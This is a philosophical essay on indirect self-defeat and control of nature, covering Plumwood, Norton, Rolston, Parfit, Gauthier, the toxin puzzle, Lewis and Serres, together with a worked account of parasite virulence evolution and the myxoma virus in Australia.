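Suppose a woman who can't sleep treats this as a problem of control. Her target is being asleep, and every few minutes she checks whether she has reached it. But she has to stay awake enough to check, whereas a thermostat can measure a room's temperature without warming the room. A dinner guest who has resolved to be spontaneous has a similar problem. He keeps comparing what he says with what a spontaneous person would say, and the other guests notice the comparing.

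The woman can still want to sleep and do a good deal about it, such as giving up coffee in the evening or taking a pill. But she can't control the last stage, falling asleep, by watching whether it is happening. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl advised patients like her to lie in bed and try to stay awake, so that they would stop trying to sleep. Even this can fail, because a patient who tries to stay awake as a way of falling asleep may soon start checking whether it has worked.

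She may know exactly why she is awake, so her failure doesn't depend on a false belief. By the three-line proof, she will still choose the best act open to her. But lying there without caring whether she falls asleep isn't an act she can choose for the sake of falling asleep. Someone who cared less about sleep would sleep better, so this is a small case of indirect self-defeat.

Some environmental goods look similar but are easier to obtain. A man who wants to live beside a wood that nobody manages can't get this by managing the wood. He can get it by leaving the wood alone, and he can decide to do so for exactly that reason. He only has to refrain from acting, whereas the insomniac needs a different state of mind.

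### Plumwood's argument from prudence

Val Plumwood thought that people also need a different state of mind to live safely with nature. Her diagnosis of Western reason was about a whole culture, but she drew from it an argument that should matter even to someone who cares only about human beings. As Plumwood put it in *Nature in the Active Voice*, reducing nature to its usefulness harms other species directly and is also an indirect hazard to people. We can set out the argument in five steps:

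1. A person who values nature only as a means attends to what it yields and to little else.
2. The early signs that it is near a limit often appear somewhere else.
3. So she will tend to miss these signs and go past the limit.
4. Going past the limit will harm her.
5. So even a person who cares only about human interests has a reason to stop valuing nature only as a means.

Plumwood compared this with male-centredness, which she thought damaged men as well as women because it made men insensitive to what they depended on. She also argued that a system can't last if it gives those who provide for it only the minimum they need to survive. Suppose a restaurant owner values his cook only for her cooking. He would notice at once if the food got worse, but not that she has stopped sitting down for lunch or arguing with him about the menu. He is astonished when she walks out, though a friend would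 have seen it coming for months.

The first chapter of Plumwood's *Environmental Culture* describes a real example of neglect. She found a dead penguin on a Tasmanian beach, and a vet told her it had starved. Years later, she concluded that the probable cause was a decision to let Australian fish farms import South African pilchards, which were slightly cheaper than local ones. On her account, the imported fish spread a disease that killed millions of local pilchards, leaving penguins and other sea creatures without food. But this doesn't support step 4, because her account doesn't show that the fish farms or their customers ended up worse off.

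Step 1 is doubtful as a general claim. A pilot may value her engines only as a means and still listen for the slightest change in their sound, because her life depends on them. Plumwood argues that human-centred thinking keeps people from listening to nature in this way by giving them an illusory sense of independence from it. This may be true of many people. But a person who values a river as a means of staying alive already believes she depends on it, so the illusion isn't part of the instrumental attitude itself.

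Caring about something for its own sake doesn't guarantee that people see clearly either. People who love wild horses often oppose removing them from land the horses are damaging.

The argument is still partly right. The agent that put the chance of lasting damage at 0.1 expected 149.2 from control, and a survey that would settle the matter was worth at most 4.8 to it. Suppose that the estimate is correct and the survey costs 6. A farmer who values her land only as a means will rightly refuse to pay for the survey. Her neighbour has similar land and the same true belief, but he is fond of the place and walks over it most evenings, so he learns what the survey would have told him without paying for it. On average, his land brings him 154 and hers brings her 149.2, so she would do better if she were as fond of her land as he is of his, even though she has made no mistake.

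His fondness benefits him because it leads him to look at the land but not to spare it. If he loved the land too much to risk any damage, he would hold back from the start and get only 100. It is therefore prudent to take an interest in nature, but not to make sacrifices for it.

Plumwood wanted more than this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book recommends that people start from respect for all life and approach other creatures as beings that might communicate. A decade earlier, in *Ethics and Instrumentalism*, Plumwood (1991) had rejected even the broadest instrumental accounts, such as those that value nature as a spiritual resource, because she thought they still involved human domination. This moral objection would stand even if domination did no harm to the people who practise it.

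### Norton and Rolston

The philosopher Bryan Norton thought that people could protect nature well enough without giving up a human-centred view. His "convergence hypothesis" holds that anyone who considers the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a reasonable person who believes nature has value in itself can also accept. If Norton is right, the restaurant owner's mistake was taking too narrow and short-term a view of his own interests, and he could have corrected it without becoming the cook's friend.

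Norton counts many things as human interests. In *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, Rolston writes that in a dispute about wolves in Norway, Norton would push local sheep farmers some way towards protecting the wolves, because future generations may feel the loss of wilderness deeply.

Holmes Rolston, who believes that wild things have value in themselves, answers that Norton keeps changing what counts as a human interest. The farmers wanted to sell sheep, and now they are supposed to want the tingle their grandchildren will feel when wolves howl. Rolston imagines the converted farmer saying, "I was mistaken about those sheep; the wolves are what I really want." If any concern for nature can count as a human interest, no counterexample can refute Norton's hypothesis, but the hypothesis has little content.

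He also gives cases in which human interests and nature's seem to diverge. In California, a rare fly stood in the way of a hospital and of an industrial development with 20,000 jobs. Lead shot that fell into ponds used to poison two to three million ducks and geese a year. Most of them died out of sight, and the deaths had little effect on the duck population because ducks breed readily. Norton says only that the interests of humans and other species usually converge.

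These cases count against Norton, but they don't help Plumwood's argument from prudence. If the fly is no use to anyone, a purely human-centred person loses nothing when it dies out. Hunters who ignored the poisoned ducks had as many ducks to shoot the following year. If Rolston's examples work, they show that an instrumental attitude can harm nature without harming the person who has it.

Another of Rolston's claims is more useful to her. He argues that people who cared about nature for its own sake did most of the persuading, so the two sides haven't moved towards each other equally. Weapons manufacturers and hunters resisted steel shot for decades, and he thinks concern for suffering birds drove the change. Perhaps human-centred people learn what is good for them only because others care about nature for its own sake. But this requires only that some people care in that way, and everyone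 else could stay human-centred and listen to the naturalists.

Someone might then encourage people to value nature for its own sake purely because this is good for humans. The survey article *Environmental Ethics* calls this "cynical anthropocentrism" and suggests that a person might have to hide the motive even from herself. She would be in the insomniac's position, since she doesn't value a wood for its own sake if she would stop caring about it once it was no longer useful.

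### Whether indirect self-defeat refutes a theory

Suppose Plumwood is right that people who value nature for its own sake do better even by the standard of their own interests. Parfit thought that this wouldn't show the Self-interest Theory to be false, because the theory recommends acquiring a different disposition if that would make a person's life go better. The theory is no more inconsistent here than a doctor who advises an anxious patient to think less about his health.

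The theory might even imply that people should stop believing it. This would be awkward, but it wouldn't show that the theory was false, because a true belief can be harmful. For example, a climber halfway up a cliff might do better to believe that she can't fall, even though she can.

The same defence works for instrumental rationality in general, as long as the agent's aims include whatever the new disposition would improve. But using it means conceding a good deal to the critic, because if the theory implies that the agent should give up the purely instrumental attitude, then people who accept the theory should take the same practical advice as people who accept Plumwood's argument.

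### Are acts from a useful disposition rational?

A useful disposition sometimes leads to an act that does the agent no good. Suppose a landowner comes to love her woodland and so notices a blight early, which saves her 30 units of money. Her love also makes her refuse an offer of 10 for a few old trees whose loss would have harmed neither her nor the rest of the woodland. Leaving aside any pleasure she takes in the trees, she is 20 better off than if she had never cared. Philosophers disagree about whether it was rational to refuse the 10.

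David Gauthier thought that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests to have. His main example was keeping promises. Trustworthy people gain because others are willing to make agreements with them, and Gauthier thought that most of us can't hide our intentions well enough to fake trustworthiness. He concluded that keeping a promise is rational even when breaking it would benefit the agent more, and on this view the landowner was right to refuse.

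In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and makes threats to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational for the second man to keep the coconut, even though both would die.

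Gauthier accepted this at first but later held that a person need not stick to a disposition once he knows that acquiring it made his life go worse. Parfit then changed the example so that ignoring threats had saved the man's life some time ago. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so under the revised view he must still keep the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

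Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the time of the act. That would resolve the coconut case, but he would have to give up his conclusion about promises. Being trustworthy helps a person when she makes an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, she may be able to profit by secretly breaking it. Breaking it would then be rational under the new requirement.

In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The burning does no good, because the robber already knows that the man is mad. It was rational for the man to take the drug and become disposed to act this way, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts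 was itself rational.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his view. An early version of this argument started from the Self-interest Theory. Parfit quotes Shelly Kagan's objection to that version. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its implication that we should believe Gauthier's view doesn't support that view.

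Parfit seems right to me about the manuscripts and the coconut, but his dispute with Gauthier matters less to the landowner than it might appear, because both agree that she should want to be the kind of person who loves the wood. They disagree only about whether to call her refusal rational or an irrational act that comes with having a beneficial character.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka invented a case that tests this disagreement more sharply. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would cause her a day of pain and no other harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, she will get the money tomorrow morning, whether or not she later drinks the toxin.

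Kavka argued that she can't win the money, even though it sounds easy. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning. By tomorrow afternoon, she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that, so she will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. She knows this tonight. If she can't intend to do something she believes will be irrational, she can't form the intention to drink, and she won't get the money.

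Gauthier thought that she could win. She should compare two whole courses of action, intending to drink and then drinking, or doing neither. The first brings her $1 million and a day of pain, which is clearly better than getting nothing. Drinking is rational as part of that course, so she can intend to do it. It would be better still to form the intention and then not drink, but she can't plan to do that, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink.

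Levy rejects this solution. The intention earns her the money, but drinking the toxin only causes her pain, so a good reason to have the intention isn't a reason to drink. He also argues that even if she made herself a promise by forming the intention, the promise was meant to serve her own interests, and by the afternoon she serves them better by not drinking.

If Levy is right, the woman is worse off for being rational. Someone who mistakenly thought he had to drink the toxin to keep the money could easily form the intention and get paid. The woman has true beliefs, makes no error and isn't unlucky, so her case meets the strict test for self-defeat. But the billionaire is paying for something that clear thinking makes impossible. He could just as well offer $1 million to anyone who believes that Paris is in Spain, and nobody would take that as an objection to believing what the evidence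 supports.

### People who can't change

Parfit's defence of the Self-interest Theory works only if the agent can acquire the better disposition. The woman with the toxin has only until midnight to do so. Even with more time, a person can't usually decide to love a wood, or to believe something merely because the belief would be useful. Parfit mentions drugs and hypnosis as indirect methods and grants that both have disadvantages.

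Blaise Pascal suggested a gentler method. He advised people who wanted to believe in God to behave as believers do, by going to mass and taking holy water, and expected belief to follow. A landowner who cares only about timber prices could likewise learn the names of the birds in her wood and spend time with people who are fond of it. She might come to care about the wood, as long as she didn't keep checking whether she cared yet. But the result is hard to predict and hard to reverse. Like the man with the coconut, she might be unable to set her new attitude aside when it becomes dangerous.

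If she can't change, the theory is still correct about which of the acts open to her she should choose. Her position is much like that of Parfit's driver, who stays stranded in the desert because he can't make a believable promise. It's fair to say that her purely instrumental character is bad for her, but that depends on her surroundings. A person who lived among robbers might do better without any attachments for them to threaten.

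### Lewis on remaking human nature

A landowner who learns to love her wood has changed her own goals. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, thought that control over human goals could go much further and leave people with no way to decide what to want. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he pointed out that what people call power over nature is often power of some people over others. He imagined a few planners, the Conditioners, who can give later generations any values they like. His argument about them goes roughly like this:

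1. The planners have to choose what people will value.
2. To choose for a reason, they need a standard that they accept as binding.
3. They regard all values, including their own, as products of nature that they can alter.
4. So they accept no standard as binding and can only follow their strongest impulses.
5. Those impulses come from causes such as heredity, digestion and the weather.
6. So when human beings finally control human nature, nature controls them.

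On an instrumental view, step 4 doesn't follow. Suppose a planner wants the next generation to be honest. That wish is enough to guide her choices, whether or not she thinks anything makes it binding. She could take a drug that would stop her caring about honesty, but that doesn't give her a reason to take it. If she did, she would stop promoting the honesty she now wants. An agent judges its options by the goals it has when it chooses, so it nearly always has a reason to protect those goals.

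Lewis would answer that the planner is still obeying an impulse that nature happened to give her. This may be true, but everyone's goals have causes, including the goals of people who have never tried to remake anybody. His real complaint, like Horkheimer's, is that people who have given up on objective values can't say why one goal is better than another. If he is right, instrumental rationality is missing something, but the planner still achieves her goals just as well. The people she remakes have the most to fear, and they have no say in the matter.

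Lewis's worry is more serious if the change comes in small steps. Suppose that every year, the planner agrees to care 5 per cent less about honesty in exchange for something else she wants. After twenty years, she cares only about 36 per cent as much as she did at the start (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). She might well have refused to make the whole change at once. If she foresees the result, she has a reason to set a limit before the first bargain, while she still cares enough to do so.

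### Means that become ends

Most changes of this kind are unplanned. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people first want money for what it will buy and often end up wanting it for itself. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who follow rules so faithfully that the rules become their goal, even when following them defeats the organisation's purpose. Control seems especially likely to have this effect because it gives people a daily target, while they may seldom think about the purpose behind it.

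Suppose a man wants quiet evenings beside his garden pond. Without equipment, these evenings are worth 10 a year to him. With pumps and gauges to keep the water clear, they are worth 16. But he may come to care about the readings for their own sake and spend his evenings adjusting the pumps. By his present goals, such evenings are worth only 2 a year, and he would never go back.

Let q be the chance each year that his goals change in this way, and let his discount factor be 0.9. If V is the value of the equipment by his present goals, then

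V = 16 + 0.9 × [(1 − q)V + q × 20]

The 20 is the value of getting 2 a year forever, or 2/(1 − 0.9). The equipment is worth 160 if his goals will never change, about 117 if q is 5 per cent, and only 70 if q is 20 per cent. Doing without it is worth 100, so he should do without it if q is more than about 8.3 per cent. A change in his goals is another kind of damage to count, like the salt in the farmer's field, and if he foresees it he can choose to do without the equipment.

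People often don't foresee this change in their goals, and it may be hard to recognise even afterwards. The man's control has failed by the goals he began with, but it is a great success by the goals he has now, because he loves adjusting pumps. The impatient farmer did worse by the standards she had in any of her five springs, whereas whether the man did worse depends on which of his goals we use. The change isn't always for the worse. Mill was glad that people come to want virtue for its own sake, which he thought happens in much the same way as they come to want money.

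The reply that rational agents protect their goals is also a problem for Norton. If a sheep farmer suspects that living among wolves would make him care more about wolves than sheep, his present goals give him a reason to keep the wolves out. Norton could say that the farmer's deeper aims, such as a good life for his grandchildren, would stay the same, and that the wolves would serve them. That may be true of some farmers, but one who cares only about his sheep would have to become a different sort of person before he could agree.

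## What parasites and their hosts show

Parasites are the usual analogy for control that destroys the controller, though a parasite has no goals and no attitude towards its host. A parasite lives off its host, so if it exploits the host too well, it kills the host and dies too. Parasites that last must therefore spare their hosts. By the same reasoning, a controller that wants to last must spare the environment it controls.

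If this is right, the environmental critics have evidence that doesn't depend on human psychology or Western culture. The evidence holds only if parasites do become less harmful to their hosts over time, which biologists have argued about for more than a century.

### A contract with nature

The French philosopher Michel Serres applied the analogy to humanity and the Earth in *The Natural Contract* (1990). He took "mastery" and "possession" from Descartes to sum up the modern attitude to nature, and argued that unlimited mastery turns against the masters. People have become powerful enough to change the planet's atmosphere. The changed atmosphere affects all of them, so they are again subject to nature, as their ancestors were.

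Serres compares this with the life of a parasite, which takes everything from its host and gives nothing back. It harms the host without realising that it is condemning itself, since a dead host can neither feed nor house it. Even microbes disappear at the end of an epidemic, he writes, because they run out of carriers. People must therefore choose "either death or symbiosis", in which each partner gives the other something in return.

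Serres thought this conclusion would have no effect unless people wrote it into law, which he defined as the least that a group does to limit parasitism among its members. The Declaration of the Rights of Man gave rights to every man but left everything else as property for men to use. He proposed adding a natural contract, unsigned like the social contract, under which things would become legal subjects and people would owe nature as much as they took from it.

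Like Plumwood, he blamed remoteness for people's failure to change. Administrators, journalists and scientists work indoors and think in financial years, daily bulletins and recent journal articles. Peasants and sailors, who lived out in the weather and had to think further ahead, no longer have a say. He compared modest reforms, such as burning somewhat less fuel, to cutting a ship's speed by a tenth when it is heading for rocks at twenty-five knots, without changing course.

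A second example of a ship, from Serres, matters more to the argument. Sailors keep the peace because they cannot leave the ship, and fighting would wreck it before either side won. Achilles, by contrast, could withdraw to his tent when he quarrelled with the other Greeks at Troy. Serres thought that humanity as a whole had reached the sailors' position, because it now fills the Earth and has nowhere else to withdraw to.

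His human parasites go wrong because they don't realise what they are doing, so this is not strictly self-defeat. Once they realise it, they have an ordinary instrumental reason to stop. He says people must learn to "master our mastery", which sounds like a call for better control. Reciprocity, however, requires more than survival does. A farmer who wants to keep her field has to put back only what next year's wheat will need, which may be much less than she has taken from it.

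### Parasites who prosper

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used the word "parasite" in a different sense, to mean someone who gains a benefit by shifting all or part of its cost onto other people. An example is a factory owner who saves money by letting his smoke drift over his neighbours' houses. Gauthier distinguished parasites from free-riders, who enjoy something without paying their share, as a captain does when he steers by a lighthouse that other shipowners paid for.

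Gauthier thought that rational people could bargain fairly only if they accepted a rule against worsening one another's situation, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that the rule doesn't forbid merely failing to make others better off, and that a person worsens others' situation only if they would have fared better without that person there. The captain doesn't worsen the other shipowners' situation, because they would have paid for their lighthouse anyway, but the factory worsens its neighbours' situation, because they would have had clean air without it.

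A parasite in Gauthier's sense need not suffer. The directors of the irrigation company are parasites because they keep the revenue while the farmers are left with the salt, and they may benefit greatly from this arrangement. So correctly calling someone a parasite does not show that he is defeating his own goals.

### Why biologists stopped expecting harmless parasites

The avirulence hypothesis is the belief that parasites evolve to be harmless. In *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) trace it to a 1904 work by Smith. It was still common decades later, when Anderson and May (1982) complained in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites* that most textbooks dismissed the whole subject with unsupported statements that "successful" parasites become harmless.

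The hypothesis rested on the idea that killing the host is a poor long-term strategy for a parasite. But natural selection favors the strain that is spreading fastest at the time, even if its success harms the species later. Suppose that each host with a mild strain infects two others before recovering, and each host with a deadly strain infects three others before dying. If each strain starts in one host and there are plenty of hosts left, the mild strain will cause 32 new infections in the fifth round and the deadly one 243, so the deadly strain will be taking over even though it kills every host it infects.

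The observations didn't support the hypothesis either. If it were true, new diseases should start out severe and become milder with time. Acevedo and colleagues note that evidence of such a decline is scarce, and that some new pathogens become more harmful for a while. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* dates the first important criticisms to the 1940s, although the new view didn't prevail until a few decades later.

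Some parasites seem to do little harm to hosts they have long lived with. The myxoma virus, for example, causes only a harmless skin growth in the tapeti, the South American rabbit in which it evolved. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* cites May and Anderson's 1983 objection to the textbook view that such harmlessness is the natural end point of parasite evolution. Parasites would all reach that point only if the harm they do affected neither how easily they spread nor how long their hosts stay infectious.

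### The trade-off model

Anderson and May asked which strain spreads best, instead of what would suit the parasite in the long run. The usual measure of spread is R0, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is still open to infection. In the form that later writers generally use,

R0 = β(α)/(μ + γ + α)

All the quantities on the right are daily rates. Virulence, α, is the extra death rate that the parasite causes, μ is the death rate from everything else, and γ is the recovery rate. An infected host infects β(α) others per day, a number that may depend on α. An infection ends when the host recovers or dies, so it lasts 1/(μ + γ + α) days on average. R0 is the number of new infections per day multiplied by this average duration.

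The strain with the highest R0 tends to displace the others because it can keep spreading when fewer hosts are open to infection. If one strain has an R0 of 2 and another an R0 of 3, the first stops growing when only half of the hosts are open to infection, because each case then causes one new case. The second keeps growing until only a third are open to infection. By then, each case of the first strain causes less than one new case, so that strain dies out.

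The best level of harm depends on how β changes with α. If harm does nothing for transmission, β is constant, and R0 is highest when α is zero. This is the avirulence hypothesis. But a parasite usually has to multiply in order to spread, and the same multiplication damages the host. If transmission rises in proportion to harm, so that β = kα, then

R0 = kα/(μ + γ + α)

This rises towards k as α increases but never reaches it, so a strain that does more harm always spreads better.

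Between these extremes, transmission may rise with harm but level off. Suppose that β = k√α, so that doubling the harm increases transmission by only about 41 per cent. R0 is then highest where its slope is zero, which is where

(μ + γ + α)/(2√α) = √α

Multiplying both sides by 2√α gives μ + γ + α = 2α, so the best virulence is α = μ + γ. If μ is 0.01 a day and γ is 0.09 a day, the best virulence is 0.10 a day. The table shows R0 for an example of each case.

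| Virulence (α) | R0 if β is always 0.3 | R0 if β = √α | R0 if β = 3α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.50 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 2.40 |

In the square-root case, the most successful strain shortens the average infection from ten days to five and kills half of the hosts it infects. When the curve levels off more slowly, the most successful strain kills a larger share. If β is proportional to α^s, with s between 0 and 1, that share is s, so when s is 0.9 the strain kills nine in ten.

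If μ rises to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the best virulence in the square-root case rises to 0.14. Parasites of short-lived hosts therefore do more harm, because they gain less by keeping alive a host that will probably die soon anyway. The tenant with the insecure lease had a similar reason to water heavily.

A parasite can also reduce its transmission by harming its host, even before the host dies. A host who is ill in bed spreads less infection than one who goes about as usual, as *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* points out in restating the trade-off in light of the COVID-19 pandemic.

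### Myxoma virus in Australia

The best-known test of these ideas began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus as pest control against European rabbits, which had no resistance to it. According to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022), the original strain killed 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days. Within a few months the virus had killed tens of millions of rabbits, perhaps hundreds of millions.

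Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus on their mouthparts after probing a rabbit's infected skin. The virus doesn't multiply inside them, so it spreads best from a rabbit that survives for some time with plenty of virus in its skin. Within two years, slightly weaker strains had taken over, even though people were still releasing the virulent virus. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that these strains still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits. From 1951 to 1980, most strains killed between 60 and 95 per cent, in an average of 17 to 28 days.

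According to *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, Anderson and May kept the transmission rate, β, constant when they applied their model to these strains, rather than assuming that harm increases transmission. They used data showing that rabbits recovered more slowly from the more lethal strains. Infections with weak strains ended early because the rabbits recovered, and those with highly lethal strains ended early because the rabbits died, so a strain in between had the longest infections. Massad later reached a similar result from data on transmission.

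This partly supports the analogy, since the strain that killed almost every rabbit became less common as strains that killed more slowly spread. But the rabbits were also evolving resistance. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, found that resistance in Australia rose quickly at first, levelled off for ten years, and then rose quickly again after European rabbit fleas arrived and began to carry the virus.

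The virus then became more dangerous again, at least to rabbits without resistance. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most viruses collected in the 1990s made the immune systems of such rabbits collapse, in a condition similar to septic shock. Some killed the rabbits faster than the original strain had. Kerr and colleagues later tested fourteen viruses collected between 2012 and 2015. These ranged from strains that killed every laboratory rabbit within about two weeks to one that killed fewer than half the rabbits of a partly resistant breed. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* found a similar range in British viruses.

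Kerr and colleagues suggest that the killing may be a side effect. Inflammation produces scabs, which keep insects away from infected skin, so a virus that suppresses this inflammation can spread from a resistant rabbit for longer. In a rabbit without resistance, the same suppression may let bacteria spread through the whole body. In an earlier experiment, an antibacterial drug extended rabbits' average survival after infection with a 1993 virus from 11.7 to 16.1 days, but such drugs had made no difference with the original strain. The researchers therefore warn against comparing the new death rates directly with the old ones. The tests also don't show how many resistant wild rabbits the recent strains kill.

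Even with these caveats, the virus hasn't become harmless to the rabbit. In the several decades after the weaker strains of the 1950s, greater resistance in the rabbits seems to have favoured viruses that were better at overcoming it. Accounts of the outbreak that stop at the weaker strains leave this out.

### What other studies have found

Acevedo and colleagues searched more than 6,000 papers for measurements of the relationships on which the trade-off model depends, and found 29 usable studies. Parasites that multiplied faster did more harm and spread more. In the studies that met the strictest criteria, a rise of one standard deviation in multiplication was associated with a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations in harm and 0.95 in transmission. These figures come from only eight and four studies, respectively, and the link with harm is no longer statistically significant without one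 study of monarch butterflies.

The model predicts moderate harm only if transmission levels off as harm increases. Otherwise, selection favours ever greater harm. The researchers found no statistically significant levelling-off, and the nine studies that compared harm with transmission directly showed no clear relationship between the two. Only Anderson and May's own study had suitable data on recovery. With so few studies and such variable results, the researchers could easily have missed a real levelling-off, so this part of the model is unconfirmed rather than refuted.

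The evidence for the prediction about short-lived hosts is somewhat stronger. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, describe experiments in which researchers controlled how long the hosts lived. Parasites whose hosts died early evolved to be more harmful than those whose hosts died late. However, when Ebert and Mangin repeatedly replaced 80 per cent of a host population, the parasites became less harmful. Later theorists attributed this to reduced competition, because the replacements left fewer strains sharing each host.

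### When the host's death costs nothing

The reward for sparing a host disappears if the parasite can spread after killing it. Suppose that a living host infects 0.3 others a day however much harm the parasite does, and that each host the parasite kills infects another D from its body. Then

R0 = (0.3 + αD)/(μ + γ + α)

With μ + γ at 0.10, a harmless infection causes 3 new infections. The best virulence is still zero if D is less than 3, but if D is more than 3, R0 rises with every increase in α. When D is 5, for example, raising α from zero to 0.40 raises R0 from 3 to 4.6. The parasite in *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* can spread only by killing its host.

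A related idea, the "Curse of the Pharaoh", is that a parasite that can survive for a long time outside any host may evolve to be more lethal, because it loses less when its host dies. The name refers to Lord Carnarvon, who died mysteriously after entering Tutankhamun's tomb. In early models, this happened only when infections were not in a steady state, but in later ones it happened under more general conditions, including when a parasite spreads only after its host has died. Cressler and colleagues report a comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites in which the more lethal ones, such as smallpox, generally lasted longer outside the body. But a comparison of 16 viruses that infect bacteria found the opposite, and Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the idea by changing how a parasite spreads.

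Outside intervention can also shield a parasite from the consequences of harming its host. Since about 1970, poultry farmers have vaccinated chickens against Marek's disease. The vaccines keep infected birds alive but don't stop them from spreading the virus, which has become more virulent. Strains that would once have killed their hosts too quickly to spread can now persist in vaccinated flocks. Penn State quotes Andrew Read, who worked on both this virus and the myxoma virus, warning that methods of this kind could speed up the evolution of deadlier viruses.

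### Strains that share a host

Now suppose that every host carries two unrelated strains instead of one. The host's death rate depends on their combined virulence, and each strain's share of the new infections equals its share of that virulence. In the square-root case, with μ + γ still at 0.10, the two strains together would spread best at a combined virulence of 0.10, or 0.05 each. The table shows how many new infections a strain causes from one host, depending on the other strain's virulence.

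| Virulence of this strain | Other strain at 0.05 | Other strain at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.75 |

Whatever the other strain does, the more harmful version causes more infections, so it spreads through the population. Once both strains have become more harmful, each causes 0.75 new infections per host instead of 0.79. A strain that then doubled its virulence again, to 0.20, would cause 0.91. In this example, selection favors more harm at every level of virulence.

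The strains are in the same position as Parfit's fishermen. If one strain did less harm, it would not save the host, because the other strain would keep damaging it. The less harmful strain would also lose some of its share of new infections to the other. Strains can evolve to do only moderate harm if they are close relatives, because the new infections one gives up then go to others with mostly the same genes.

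Some evidence suggests that this competition happens. Cressler and colleagues describe experiments on rodent malaria in which the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections. In water fleas infected with several strains of bacteria, the most virulent strains spread most, and the hosts suffered about as much as they would have from the worst strain alone.

### Many hosts or one

A supply of fresh hosts also favours harmful strains. Early in an epidemic, when almost every host is uninfected, a strain's success depends on how fast its infections multiply rather than on how few uninfected hosts it needs to persist. In the square-root example, a strain with an α of 0.10 grows by about 0.116 a day. A strain with an α of 0.25 grows by 0.15 a day, although it kills about 71 per cent of its hosts instead of half. After 30 days, the milder strain has multiplied about 33 times and the more harmful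 one about 90 times. The milder strain will win eventually because it has the higher R0, but only once uninfected hosts become scarce.

Researchers have seen this happen with lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. It can burst a bacterium and spread to others, or insert itself into the bacterium's DNA and pass to its descendants. In an experiment that Cressler and colleagues describe, a strain that mostly burst its hosts dominated early, but a strain that mostly stayed inside them took over as infection became common. The experimenters had predicted both stages with a model.

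Parasites that pass from parent to offspring depend on their hosts surviving and reproducing, and they generally do less harm. Cressler and colleagues think both comparisons and experiments strongly support this, and *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports the same effect in plants. Experiments with viruses that infect bacteria have also produced milder strains by preventing the viruses from moving far, so that a harmful strain uses up the hosts around it and cannot reach others. The analogy therefore holds for parasites whose success depends on the hosts they already have.

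### From parasites to people

A parasite usually dies when it kills its host. But by then it may have left thousands of descendants in other hosts, and natural selection favours the parasites that leave the most descendants, not those that live longest. Parasites can therefore last without sparing their hosts. The myxoma virus has lasted in Australia since 1950, mainly through strains that killed most of the unprotected rabbits they infected. Serres's choice between death and symbiosis leaves out parasites that do serious harm indefinitely.

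Selection also does not protect a parasite from destroying itself. A new strain that spreads faster than its rivals will displace them, even if it later kills off the whole host population and disappears with it. Selection has no foresight, with or without a host. Some bacteria, for example, poison the medium they grow in. A rational agent may foresee the harm and hold back, so a parasite's failure to do so is poor evidence that rational agents will fail.

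Parasites' lack of foresight also weakens any hope that people will become restrained as parasites sometimes do. The first myxoma strain lost out to milder strains across millions of rabbits, many of which died in the process, rather than becoming milder within any one rabbit. There is no similar population of Earths in which more careful civilisations could replace the others, so if people are to spare the Earth, they will have to do it by foresight or agreement, or by responding to damage while there is still time.

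The other major difference is that humanity has only one host. A parasite with only one host gains nothing from infecting others, and the host will live longest if the parasite does it no harm. So the conclusion that a controller must spare what it depends on is more convincing for humanity than for most parasites, if humanity wants to last and doesn't heavily discount the future. But this conclusion comes from Serres's ship, which nobody can leave, and doesn't depend on the existence of parasites.

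Most of the agents who control parts of the environment are companies, governments and landowners. Unlike humanity as a whole, many of them can move on when they have used up what they have. Engels's Cuban planters, who could leave with their profits, were like a virus with plenty of fresh rabbits to infect. Even agents who can't leave share the Earth with others, and if one of them holds back, the others may take more, as the second strain does in a shared host.

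## Many agents sharing one environment

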